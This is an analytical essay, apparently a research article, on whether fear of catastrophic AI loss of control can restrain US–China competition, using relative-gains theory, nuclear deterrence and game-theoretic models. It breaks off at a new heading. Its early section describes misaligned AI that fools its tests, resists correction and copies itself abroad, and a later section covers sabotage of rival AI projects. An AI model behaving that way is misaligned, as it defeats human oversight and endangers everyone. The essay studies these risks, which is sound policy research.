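# Does a Shared Risk of AI Catastrophe Override Competition for Relative Gains Between States?

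## Relative gains, shared catastrophe and what "override" would mean

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and many people in both countries see a lead in AI as a source of wealth and military power. Some researchers argue that if either country built a system that people could no longer control, the disaster could ruin both. They conclude that the two governments have a stronger reason to cooperate than to compete. Others agree, at least in part, that this danger exists, but expect the competition to continue.

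Theorists of international politics have argued for decades about a more general form of this question. A state's absolute gains are what it gains or loses, regardless of what its rival gets. Its relative gains are how its gains compare with its rival's. A state that cared only about absolute gains would sign any agreement that left it better off, but one that cares about relative gains may refuse such an agreement because its rival would gain more.

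### Why a rival's profit can look like a loss

Realist theorists start from the fact that no authority stands above states, a condition they call anarchy. Kenneth Waltz set out the best-known modern version of realism in 1979. *Reckless States and Realism*, an essay on his theory, reduces it to two assumptions, that states are the main actors in an anarchic system and that their primary motive is to survive. Waltz deduced that states will care greatly about their place in the balance of power and will try to be somewhat stronger than their likely rivals, since this improves their chances of survival without guaranteeing it.

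The same reasoning raises doubts about cooperation. A state that signs a trade agreement cannot be sure that its partner, if it earns more from the deal, won't spend the surplus on weapons, and no court will stop the partner from using them. An agreement that makes both sides richer can therefore leave one of them less safe.

Joseph Grieco turned this worry into an argument against the "neoliberal institutionalists", theorists such as Robert Keohane who held that states can cooperate under anarchy if institutions help them to monitor one another and make their promises credible. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that these theorists had misread the problem. An agreement can fail even if nobody cheats, because a state will stay out, leave or limit its commitment when it believes that its partners are gaining more. He proposed a formula for how such a state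 values an agreement:

U = V − k(W − V)

U is the value the state places on the agreement, V is its own payoff, W is its partner's payoff, and k measures how sensitive the state is to the gap between the two payoffs. Grieco held that k is always above zero, even between allies, so a gap in the partner's favour lowers U and a gap in the state's favour raises it.

In *Neo-institutional realism*, Lieshout (1992) describes a state that expects to gain 25 units from an agreement and expects its partner to gain 60, a gap of 35. If k is 0.7, U is 25 − (0.7 × 35) = 0.5, which is only just positive, so the state signs. If k were 0.8, U would be −3, and the state would turn down a gain of 25 units.

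Lieshout meant the example as a criticism. Grieco had written that a state refuses whenever its partner gains more, but under his own formula a state with a low enough k accepts. Lieshout also objected that Grieco had left out what happens to a state that refuses. A state may hate that its ally will profit far more from an alliance, he argued, but it will still join if the alliance saves it from certain destruction by a common enemy. A shared catastrophe can enter the theory in the same way, as a consequence of refusing.

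A state's k need not be fixed, either. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) recounts the political scientist Robert Powell's argument that the debate had mistaken an effect for a cause. In his view, states worry about relative gains when their security environment makes a rival's gains dangerous. Rousseau (2002), in *Motivations for choice*, found that the strength of this worry varied with a person's beliefs, the opponent and the situation. If k can change with circumstances, a shared danger might lower it, and a technology that promises military dominance might raise it.

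### A catastrophe that would not stop at borders

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims other than those its developers or users intended. It can happen because developers train modern systems on examples and rewards instead of writing down their aims line by line, and the resulting aims can be close to what the developers wanted but not the same. For example, a system rewarded for passing tests may learn to fool the tests. In a weak system this is a nuisance, since users can notice the fault and retrain the system or switch it off. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The main fear is that both will occur together, in a system capable enough to resist correction while it pursues an aim that is bad for people.

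Such a system would be software, and it could copy itself to computers in other countries. If it sought computing power, energy or freedom from interference, it would come into conflict with people wherever they stood in its way, and the government that had paid for it would be no safer than any other. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, argue on this basis that the United States and China share an interest in human survival, while their interests diverge on relative gains and the distribution of power. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, apply the same idea in a model of two competing AI firms, which they think might also apply to the two countries. In the model, the risk of disaster depends on whichever firm is more capable, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, so the firm that is behind is exposed to the risk the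 leader creates.

That is an assumption of the model, though, and in practice it would depend on scale. An AI system that crippled its own country's electricity grid would be a disaster for that country and a strategic gain for its rival. Only the largest failures are shared in the way the argument requires, and those are also the hardest to establish. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished from Forbes, describes governments as converging on four dangers: attacks on computer systems, biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot reliably predict or control. It describes the last as the most debated and the hardest to define.

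Some authors use "catastrophe" more broadly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models an AI race in which both sides may end with nothing, and the catastrophes it covers include war between the racing powers and misuse as well as loss of control. The difference matters because war comes from an enemy's choice, while loss of control is a self-generated risk, a danger to a state from its own technology. Self-generated risk differs from the mutual vulnerability of nuclear rivals, in which neither can protect itself from destruction, whatever lead it holds.

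Grieco's formula shows why a shared catastrophe looks like a promising ground for cooperation. If the disaster destroys both states alike, V and W are the same enormous loss, so the gap between them is zero and the k term drops out. Even a state preoccupied with its rank should want to avoid that outcome. But restraint does not guarantee safety, and racing brings some chance of disaster and some chance of a lead. If no disaster happens, the full gap between V and W remains.

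### Two dilemmas and common knowledge

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint to a race. Two filling stations on the same road may be in one. Each owner earns more by charging a low price, whether the other's price is high or low, so both cut their prices and earn less than if neither had.

In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt or an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if the other restrains itself, but races if it expects the other to race. For example, two colleagues on holiday in the same week would each rather ignore office email as long as the other does. If one starts answering, the other will look idle and will answer too. Whether they both ignore email or both answer it depends on what each expects the other to do.

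Common knowledge matters here, meaning something both sides know, know that the other knows, and so on without end. If the manager privately tells each colleague that nobody need answer email that week, neither knows whether the other has heard, and a nervous one may still log in. If the manager tells them together, that doubt disappears.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race between states as a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a state's security as its own capability minus a fraction or multiple of its rival's, and describes domination by a rival as an immediate risk and misalignment as a prospective one. It concludes that each state will cut its work on safety to the minimum. But its measure of security leaves out the harm that misalignment would do, so the result does not show how states that feared that harm would behave.

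A shared risk of catastrophe may turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. If racing alone is risky enough, a state will prefer to hold back when its rival does. But a state that expects its rival to race will face the danger from the rival's system anyway, and stopping would add the danger of defeat. The same fear of catastrophe is therefore compatible with either joint restraint or a race, depending on what each side expects of the other.

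Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, listed what makes cooperation more likely: little to lose from being exploited, little to gain from exploiting others, large gains from mutual cooperation, serious harm when both sides refuse, and an expectation on each side that the other will cooperate. A shared catastrophe makes mutual refusal more harmful, but it does not by itself reduce what a state can gain by racing while others hold back.

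Concern for relative gains makes cooperation harder, because a state that races while its rival waits gains a lead as well as a product, but how much harder is uncertain. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, concluded that this concern impedes cooperation between two actors, but matters much less if the underlying game is not a prisoner's dilemma, and less still with more than two competitors. The AI rivalry is close to his two-actor case, so the effect of relative gains depends largely on whether the shared danger has changed the underlying game from a prisoner's dilemma into something else.

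Repetition, the standard remedy for a prisoner's dilemma, may not be available either. Rivals who will meet again can punish cheating, but *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* argues that a game in which one side can eliminate the other is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Anyone who believes that the winner of an AI race will dominate permanently should expect no later round in which to punish cheating. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that belief, arguing that winning the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work) would not obviously give a decisive advantage.

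### The claim, step by step

The argument that a shared risk of catastrophe overrides competition has six premises and a conclusion:

1. Racing to build more capable AI carries a serious chance of a catastrophic loss of control, and restraint would lower it.
2. The catastrophe would strike rival states alike, whichever of them built the system.
3. No state can remove the danger by its own efforts, for instance by staying ahead and spending part of its lead on safety.
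4. Leaders on both sides believe steps 1 to 3, and their belief is common knowledge.
5. They give the danger more weight than the advantage of winning and the fear that their rival will win.
6. Each side has enough assurance that the other will keep to an agreement.
7. The rivals therefore cooperate where the pursuit of relative gains would otherwise have stopped them.

The usual objections apply to particular steps. Experts dispute how likely a loss of control is, which weakens step 1 and makes step 4 harder to reach. The danger comes from a state's own laboratories, which officials may trust more than they trust an enemy. This affects steps 4 and 5. The winner keeps its gains if nothing goes wrong, which also affects step 5.

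Step 6 can fail even if everyone accepts the other steps. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* models the race that follows when a state breaks an agreement. In the model, the first state to break it has about an even chance of winning if its rival detects the breach quickly, and a much better chance if it can build a lead in secret.

*Against racing to AGI* concludes that racing is in nobody's self-interest, because it raises catastrophic risk and because cooperation can also limit the threat of a dominant rival. Even if that is right, whether states refrain from racing depends on what their leaders believe and whom they trust.

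### Three strengths of "override"

In its strongest sense, "override" means that rival states stop trying to get ahead of each other in AI. In a weaker sense, it means that they agree to capability limits, which restrict how powerful a system either side may build, or how fast, but keep competing in other ways. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) addresses the weaker sense. It derives conditions under which a frontrunner and a laggard would each choose, out of self-interest, a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

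The weakest sense of "override" is narrow cooperation, meaning agreements that reduce accidents or misunderstandings without limiting either side's capabilities. Brundage and Werner want the two governments to develop guardrails against catastrophic harm "without giving up on vigorous competition". GCSP similarly proposes common arrangements for testing new systems and reporting incidents, and expects the powers to keep competing over chips, capital and capability.

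Much of the dispute comes from confusing narrow cooperation, limits on capabilities and an end to competition. One writer may conclude from the hotlines between Cold War rivals that common danger restrains rivalry, while another concludes that it does not, because the same rivals kept building weapons. Both can be right, because the hotlines are an example of narrow cooperation, whereas the weapons are evidence about whether rivals will limit their capabilities or stop competing.

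The weakest sense of "override" is the easiest to satisfy because it hardly requires states to set competition aside. A hotline or a shared procedure for reporting accidents gives neither side much of an edge, so the gap in Grieco's formula is small and even a state with a high k can sign. Capability limits are the harder test because they require a state to give up a lead, or the hope of one, which realists say it will not do.

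Several kinds of evidence bear on the claim. Nuclear deterrence is the closest precedent for step 2, and formal models identify which combinations of danger and reward make restraint rational. Laboratory games and crisis simulations show how people choose when a common loss threatens them. Research on judgement helps with step 5 because it compares how people weigh dangers from enemies and from accidents. Cold War agreements and climate and ozone diplomacy show how states responded to earlier shared dangers. The evidence on step 4 comes from expert surveys and government statements, and the evidence on step 7 comes from the conduct of the United States and China on AI, which so far covers only a few years.

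## The argument from nuclear deterrence and where the comparison breaks

The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other for more than forty years but never went to war with each other. Many strategists credit nuclear weapons, which eventually gave each country the means to destroy the other. If fear of a common disaster restrained those two governments, it might also restrain the United States and China in their competition over AI.

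### How superiority could lose its meaning

Robert Jervis gave the fullest statement of the nuclear case in his 1989 book *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution*. The book opens with the claim that nobody can win an all-out nuclear war. This holds only if each side has a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker in return. Once both sides have one, they are mutually vulnerable whether or not either government likes it, which is why Jervis called mutual assured destruction "a fact, not a policy". Four scholars reread the book thirty years later for *Book Review Roundtable*, with an introduction by Gavin and a reply from Jervis.

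Before nuclear weapons, an enemy usually had to defeat a country's army to reach the cities behind it, so a stronger army made those cities safer. With nuclear missiles, a state losing on the battlefield can still destroy the winner's cities, even if the winner has a bigger arsenal. Kenneth Waltz's realism had led him to expect states to watch the balance of power closely. But *Waltzing to Armageddon?* in The National Interest reports that he held that "force comparisons are irrelevant" when no state can be confident of disarming another.

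Jervis applied the point to relative gains. Paul Nitze, a long-serving American official, and Colin Gray, a strategist, took winning a nuclear war to mean ending it in better shape than the enemy. Jervis replied that this ignored whether the winner would regret having fought. Grieco's formula gives a similar answer when the losses are large enough. If a war cost the winner 900 units and the loser 1,000, and the winner's k were 0.7, the winner would value the war at −900 + (0.7 × 100) = −830, so finishing ahead would make up for only 70 of the 900 units lost.

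If nuclear weapons had the influence he expected, Jervis wrote, the superpowers would stay at peace, crises would be rare, neither side would push a bargaining advantage to the limit, and political outcomes would depend little on who had more weapons. This could hold even if no one believed that a government would deliberately choose suicide. Thomas Schelling, an economist on whose work Jervis drew, had argued that any fight between nuclear powers might escalate beyond their control, and that this possibility was frightening enough. In a memo that reached President Kennedy during the 1961 Berlin crisis, Schelling advised that if the United States did use nuclear weapons, it should choose targets that raised the enemy's sense of risk, whatever their value in battle. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev expressed the general conclusion in a 1985 joint statement that "a nuclear war cannot be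 won and must never be fought."

### The same argument about AI

The deterrence argument applies to AI if an AI race takes the place of nuclear war. If the race ends with a system that nobody controls, the country that built it has won nothing. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept that a state endangers every other state if it loses control of its AI in a hurried bid for superiority.

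Miles Brundage, who co-wrote *America First Meets Safety First*, makes a fuller case for cooperation in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House and the think tank RAND. He starts from commercial competition, noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a safety policy that let the company relax its safeguards if others did. He adds that outside testers now got days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for months. He expects governments to face the same pressure as they adopt AI for military use. He fears a war that automated systems escalate before people can intervene, a preemptive attack on a rival that seems about to pull ahead, a terrorist attack that AI makes possible,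 and loss of control over AI.

Brundage then compares AI with nuclear weapons. He argues that, with few exceptions, the United States and China would each prefer the other's nuclear weapons to be well secured, and that likewise neither has an interest in the other losing control of its AI. He thinks they could agree to keep people in charge of AI systems, protect the most capable systems from theft, and stop AI from helping people make weapons of mass destruction.

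But he does not expect shared interest alone to make states comply. He wants inspectors to track the specialised chips used to train advanced AI, and penalties for states that break the rules, including loss of access to chips, tariffs and, in extreme cases, military threats. As in his paper with Werner, he expects competition to continue, and he calls his goal "competitive coexistence".

### Whether the superpowers stopped competing

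The Cold War does not fit Jervis's theory well. Nina Tannenwald argues in Gavin's roundtable that if leaders had believed superiority was meaningless, they would have kept small arsenals and had no use for missile defences. Instead, each superpower deployed roughly 10,000 strategic warheads. Reagan tried to build missile defences, and in 2002 George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty that restricted them.

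Brendan Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) tries to explain the nuclear arms race. Mahnken introduced a set of essays about the book in *Book Review Roundtable*, which includes a summary by Green. Jervis's defenders usually blame the arms race on the armed services, Congress and bureaucratic interests, which they think pushed leaders into a competition that made no strategic sense. Green studied American policy from 1969 to 1979, largely through declassified documents, and concluded that the leaders had wanted the competition. For example, civilian officials pressed for options to fight a nuclear war in stages, while the military was attached to a single all-out war plan.

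Green gives three reasons why sensible leaders might compete under mutual vulnerability. First, it is often unclear who is defending the status quo. Both sides can see themselves as the defender, as over Berlin in the Cold War or Taiwan now, and expect the other to back down. Second, technology can weaken a second-strike capability, so a stalemate may not last. Third, a state that wrongly thinks it is ahead will stand firm in a crisis, while a state that correctly sees a stalemate has reason to give way. A state can therefore gain by seeming to think that nuclear war might be winnable. In 1969, Henry Kissinger had a related worry that the size of the Soviet arsenal would affect an American president's resolve in a crisis.

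In Charles Glaser's summary of their work in Gavin's roundtable, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press also stress technology, which they think is making it easier for advanced states to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before launch. They accept that a rich state can still protect its arsenal, but only with considerable cost and effort, and they expect states to exploit any chance of breaking the nuclear stalemate. Austin Long adds that some Soviet officials thought the stalemate was already failing. In the 1980s, a senior adviser to the Soviet defence ministry calculated that deterrence required the ability to hit 200 enemy targets in retaliation. He estimated that the country's land-based missiles could hit 80, rising to 150 by 2000.

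Glaser thinks the advantage still lies with the side that retaliates. A state can wreck its rival's society by hitting between tens and a few hundred targets. If it has 10,000 warheads and needs only 200 to get through, an attacker must destroy more than 98 per cent of its arsenal. Glaser also disputes the idea that states will always try to break a stalemate. A state that could weaken its rival's arsenal but would remain highly vulnerable might sensibly choose to protect its own weapons and leave the rival's alone.

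Scott Sagan, reviewing Green, defends Jervis and Waltz on different grounds. He argues that they were telling leaders how they ought to behave, so the fact that leaders ignored them does not refute their argument. Green answered that such advice implies that anyone who rejects it is irrational, and that his evidence shows officials had rational reasons for rejecting it. Even if Sagan is right, his defence does not help the argument about AI, because the claim that a shared danger will override competition is a prediction, and it fails if leaders compete anyway, however unwisely.

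In his reply, Jervis admits that he underestimated how much American leaders hoped to escape mutual vulnerability, and that he wrongly assumed Soviet submarines were safe from attack. But he maintains that when leaders bargained and tried to avoid or manage crises, they thought in terms of "the danger of absolute losses". Some of the evidence on Green's side fits this view. Green does not believe that the United States ever escaped the stalemate, although it came close. Jasen Castillo, whom Green largely persuaded, points out that Cold War studies of even limited nuclear attacks predicted tens of millions of casualties on each side. The argument continues, and Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, reject recent calls for the United States to seek nuclear superiority.

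The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because Jervis's surviving claim is about war and Green's is about weapons. Leaders were very reluctant to risk a nuclear war but kept building the means to fight one. A warhead in a silo is dangerous, but the catastrophe comes when someone fires it, so a state could join the arms race and still avoid disaster. With AI, building the system may itself be the dangerous act, because loss of control could begin while developers are still training or testing it. The Cold War is therefore fairly good evidence that a shared danger can stop rivals from using a weapon, but it gives little reason to expect the same danger to stop them from developing one.

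### A danger from one's own laboratory

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation by the enemy. A Soviet leader who considered attacking the United States had to reckon with the American missiles that would survive, and safety work in Soviet laboratories could not reduce that threat. The risk of losing control of an AI system comes from a state's own development, so a government can hope to reduce it through its own efforts, or persuade itself that it has done so. If it races and nothing goes wrong, it suffers no penalty. Its rival's restraint does not protect it from its own system either, so neither side has the leverage over the other that nuclear weapons gave the superpowers.

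A serious answer to this is that an accident does not depend on anyone's resolve. Cold War strategists worried about whether the United States would really invite its own destruction to defend West Germany. Nitze thought the threat to attack Soviet cities after deterrence had failed was hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. If a badly designed AI system is going to escape control, it will do so whether or not the rival is resolute. The nuclear danger was partly of this kind too, since neither side would have chosen the escalating war that Schelling described. But that war would still have begun with a clash between armed states, which they could avoid by keeping out of each other's way, whereas an AI accident could happen without one.

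Governments have occasionally worried about their own technology without pressure from an enemy. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that Manhattan Project scientists feared the first atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what risk would be acceptable, and Compton said three in a million. The calculated risk was lower, so the test went ahead.

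The precedent is useful but limited. The scientists took the danger seriously enough to calculate it, but the result let them proceed, so we don't know whether the project would have stopped if the estimated risk had been higher. Hendrycks and colleagues also note that this happened after Nazi Germany's defeat. They fear that in an AI race against a live competitor, officials might accept a risk of ten per cent or more because losing seemed worse.

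### How likely the catastrophe is

By the 1950s, no informed person doubted that a hydrogen bomb would destroy a city. Loss of control over a highly capable AI system is a forecast, and informed people disagree about how likely it is. A leader who puts the chance at one in a thousand may think racing is prudent, while one who puts it at one in five may think it is reckless.

The disagreement matters most for what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which each generation of AI systems designs the next without human researchers. They think running this process at full speed would probably lead to a loss of control. They also think that, without coordination, a state will decide whether to start one based on how likely it believes a loss of control to be. If so, the least worried government with enough computing power decides how much risk everyone else must bear.

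Specialists in deterrence often leave the danger of losing control of AI out of their analysis. In a paper on AI and nuclear weapons in Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon considers five security problems that RAND researchers had associated with artificial general intelligence (AGI). He writes that he has no considered view on one of them, artificial entities that threaten the world through their own agency. In the same collection, Karl Mueller sets aside the possibility that AI will take control of weapons and start wars, which he considers unlikely and avoidable in the near term. Neither argues that loss of control is impossible, but their papers would give an official seeking advice on AI little reason to fear it.

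One reply is that deterrence did not require certainty of destruction. Nobody could know whether a limited war in Europe would stay limited, but Jervis thought the risk of escalation was enough to make leaders cautious, as Lawrence Freedman explains in Gavin's roundtable. The superpowers also disagreed about how bad a nuclear war would be. In a 1975 estimate, American intelligence analysts judged that Soviet leaders probably expected their civil defences to save a core of officials and managers and to help the country survive. Both sides were careful anyway. If a small or uncertain chance of destruction restrained them, a disputed chance of losing control of AI might also restrain states.

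The reply is persuasive about probability, but it leaves out what a leader gives up by showing restraint. A leader who stepped back from a nuclear crisis usually kept most of what he had before it began. A leader who stops an AI project gives up gains the country expected, to avoid a danger that some of his advisers may think imaginary. Formal models can address how high the disputed probability must be before stopping is worthwhile.

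### What each side knows about the other's fear

If leaders in Washington and Beijing both privately feared losing control of AI, they might still race in a trust dilemma, because neither would know what to expect of the other. The nuclear superpowers knew more about each other. They could observe each other's tests and count many of each other's missiles, and Reagan and Gorbachev eventually stated their shared conclusion in public. Brundage says countries have an incentive to escape the AI race, but "a poorly perceived one today".

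A government would also struggle to prove its restraint. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, point out that civilian and military AI are closely integrated and often work identically. An inspector could not check one without seeing much of the other, so verification would expose military and economic secrets.

Green's argument about beliefs suggests that if states can gain by seeming unconvinced that nuclear war is unwinnable, they may also gain by seeming relaxed about AI. A government that admitted its alarm would give its rival a reason to keep going and wait for it to stop. Two alarmed governments could therefore each hide the fear that might have led them to cooperate.

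Still, common knowledge about nuclear weapons formed slowly. Bernard Brodie wrote in 1946 that the military's main purpose must now be to avert wars, but an American and a Soviet leader did not issue their joint statement until 1985. According to Freedman, the Soviet Union at first dismissed the American case against missile defences and accepted it only around the time of the 1970s arms talks. Even then the understanding was fragile. In the early 1980s Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, feared an American surprise attack and ordered his intelligence services to look for signs of one. So the lack of common knowledge about AI today does not show that it can never develop.

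Brundage notes that the superpowers set up hotlines only after the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened them. He doubts that AI will leave states as much time to set up such safeguards, since the strategic position could change within weeks or months. Sarah Kreps draws a nearly opposite lesson in the same collection. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period when neither side can tell how far the other has got, and that faster and more open development would shorten it. But her remedy depends on openness at least as much as on speed, and fierce competition gives companies and governments reasons to keep secrets.

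### What a lead is worth

Waltz held that a minimal deterrent "deters as well as a maximal one". If he was right, a state that agrees to stop adding warheads gives up almost nothing, because its existing weapons already deter attack. Green disagrees, arguing that the competition brought the United States peacetime benefits, such as reassuring allies and making the Soviet Union spend money inefficiently. But even the benefits he describes were modest compared with what states hope to gain from AI.

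An AI system can do useful work whether or not there is a war. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a country with enough AI chips could turn money directly into labour, and that a lead in AI would speed up every kind of military research. At the extreme, they imagine a "strategic monopoly", in which one state uses AI to find its rivals' submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to shoot down their missiles, and so escapes the nuclear stalemate. If no catastrophe occurs, the winner keeps these advantages.

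In his paper in Kreps and colleagues, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, Fearon argues that an AI lead would be worth much less against a nuclear-armed rival than people suppose. To undo mutual vulnerability, the leading state would need either to destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or to build a nearly perfect defence.

For the strike to succeed, the attacker would have to find and hit all the rival's submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse realistically, so even a superintelligent adviser could not reliably estimate the odds. The rival could also add decoys and cut its command systems off from outside networks. A perfect defence would be harder still, because missiles can change course unpredictably and a state could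 smuggle bombs into an enemy's cities. Fearon notes that Russia, worried about American missile defences, has already worked on a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo that such defences could not stop.

Fearon's favourite example is North Korea. It has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, and America has not been able to make it give them up despite having a far larger arsenal. An AI boom that multiplied America's wealth would not change that. Fearon concludes that the prospect of China reaching AGI first does not justify frantic racing or attacks on Chinese projects, and the same reasoning should reassure China.

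If Fearon is right, mutual vulnerability does matter to the AI race, but that vulnerability comes from nuclear weapons. States can tolerate falling behind in AI because they already have weapons that make conquest suicidal, whether or not AI could ever escape control. Even someone who thinks loss of control is science fiction could accept this reason for restraint. It does not show that a shared fear of AI overrides competition.

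Fearon's argument does not rule out every gain from leading in AI. He allows that better targeting could help the first state to acquire it seize territory of less than vital interest to a nuclear rival. For example, China could disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Economic gains would also remain valuable for their own sake. Leaders may not believe Fearon anyway. Mueller stresses that what decision-makers expect from AI will affect their behaviour more than what it can really do, and Green's history suggests that they will be hard to reassure. American officials kept seeking an advantage in warheads even when some of the best-known theorists in the field told them that none was possible, and they have more reason to want a lead in AI.

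Fearon does see one reason for cooperation. He worries that AI will help small groups make biological and chemical weapons, and he suggests that the United States and China may have a common interest in preventing this, as the superpowers did in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. He expects this to be harder than stopping nuclear proliferation, because the same research has large benefits and is difficult to monitor. The common enemy would be terrorists, and neither power would have to give up its position relative to the other.

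### Restraint by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang agree that states will not restrain themselves out of fear of their own AI, and propose another way to get a nuclear-style standoff. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It works as follows:

1. A state begins a project that could give it a monopoly on superintelligent AI.
2. A rival discovers the project through espionage.
3. The rival sees a threat to its survival either way. If the project escapes control, everyone is in danger, and if it succeeds, the rival may face domination.
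4. The rival therefore sabotages the project, or makes clear that it will.
5. The first state foresees this and does not make the attempt.

The sabotage could begin quietly, with insiders tampering with training data or hackers corrupting the system during training. If that failed, the rival could launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the site, and as a last resort threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a project could not protect itself from all of these attacks. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total, and still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

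*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the leading AI powers already deter each other through the threat of sabotage, and that this needs no treaty. Each side's readiness to sabotage has to be common knowledge, so that neither mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. The paper also recommends that states build large data centres far from cities and allow inspections that distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service.

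In this scheme, the threat of sabotage produces the restraint. A government certain that its own AI is safe would still hold back if it expected a rival to wreck the project. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that a government that accepts a real risk of losing control, but expects no sabotage, may well race. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium as implausible because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Fear of an AI accident is only one of the rival's possible motives for attacking, and fear of being dominated could be enough. The mechanism depends on states caring intensely about relative gains.

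A rival's threat to punish a state that races ahead is closer to nuclear deterrence than the argument from shared catastrophe is, because an enemy would carry out the punishment and take away the gains that a successful racer would otherwise keep. The two sides need not agree about how likely a loss of control is, since one alarmed rival can act alone.

But the punishment is much weaker than nuclear retaliation, which would destroy a society. Sabotage destroys only a project, which a determined government could start again somewhere else. Hendrycks and colleagues also prefer covert cyberattacks because training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which gives a saboteur cover. That cover is in tension with deterrence, because a threat deters only if its target knows about it. A government that blames bad luck for a failed training run learns nothing about its rival's resolve.

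Other contributors to Kreps and colleagues doubt that sabotage would be reliable or stabilising. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let American companies go first and copy what works, in which case it would have little reason to attack them. Brundage counts a preemptive attack on a rival's AI programme among the crises the world should try to prevent.

More seriously, Fearon's argument weakens the rival's motive to attack. If superintelligence cannot overcome a nuclear deterrent, a nuclear-armed state that falls behind does not face conquest. Falling behind is then tolerable, and bombing another nuclear power's data centres to prevent it looks reckless. The better reason to attack would be fear that the other side's AI might escape control, but a government will act on that fear only if it believes the danger is real.

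## Formal models of a race that can destroy both sides

Whether a government should stop racing depends partly on how dangerous it thinks the race is, and game theorists have built models to work out how much danger would justify stopping. The answers differ because the models rest on different assumptions about what the winner gains, what the loser suffers and whether the rival might also stop. A small example with invented numbers illustrates these assumptions.

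### How much risk a state will accept

Suppose two states each choose whether to race towards a very powerful AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If one races alone and keeps control of its system, it gets 10 and its rival gets −10. If both race and both keep control, they tie and each gets 0. If either loses control of its system, each gets −100.

Grieco's formula, U = V − k(W − V), adjusts these payoffs for a state that gives weight k to the gap between its rival's payoff, W, and its own, V. A state that races alone and succeeds values the result at G = 10 + 20k. When k is 1, G is 10 − (−10 − 10) = 30, and the rival values the same result at −30. Each side values a catastrophe at −100 whatever k is.

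Let q be the chance that a state racing alone causes a catastrophe. Racing alone is worth (1 − q)G − 100q, while joint restraint is worth 0, so racing alone pays only if

q < G / (G + 100)

A state that ignores its rival's payoff (k = 0) will race alone if the risk of catastrophe is below 9 per cent. The limit rises to 23 per cent at k = 1 and 41 per cent at k = 3, where k is the weight the state puts on relative gains. Concern for relative gains therefore makes a state accept much more risk, but it will still hold back if the risk is high enough. The exception is a state that cares only about the gap between its payoff and its rival's, which would race at any risk short of certainty because a shared catastrophe leaves the same gap as joint restraint.

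The size of the catastrophe matters as much as k does. If each side lost 1,000 instead of 100, the limit at k = 1 would fall from 23 per cent to 3 per cent. People who think a loss of control could end civilisation will therefore draw different conclusions from people who picture something closer to a bad industrial accident, even if they agree about how likely a loss of control is.

The calculation so far assumes that the rival holds back. If the rival races, the state must choose between racing and staying out. Let p be the risk of catastrophe when both race, which is probably higher than q because both are hurrying. At k = 1, racing is worth −100p. Staying out is worth −30(1 − q) − 100q, or −30 − 70q, since the state suffers either a defeat or the rival's accident. The state therefore does better by racing whenever p is below 0.3 + 0.7q. This condition is easy to meet, since even if the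 rival's system were perfectly safe (q = 0), the state would accept a risk of up to 30 per cent to avoid losing.

These two comparisons produce three different games. The table gives the value of each choice to one state when k is 1, with the better choice in bold.

| Risk if one races (q) | Risk if both race (p) | If the rival holds back | If the rival races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | **race 17**, hold back 0 | **race −20**, hold back −37 | Prisoner's dilemma |
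| 25% | 35% | race −2.5, **hold back 0** | **race −35**, hold back −47.5 | Trust dilemma |
| 25% | 50% | race −2.5, **hold back 0** | race −50, **hold back −47.5** | Restraint always wins |

In the first row, each state races whatever its rival does, and both get −20 when they could have had 0. In the second, racing alone is too dangerous to be worthwhile, but a state that expects its rival to race will still race. In the third, both states racing is so dangerous that a state would rather let its rival race alone.

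In the trust dilemma in the second row, a state loses 12.5 by holding back when its rival races, but only 2.5 by racing when its rival holds back. The shared danger makes cooperation possible but does not make it likely, because holding back is the better bet only for a state that is at least 83 per cent sure its rival will do the same.

### Cutting corners to win

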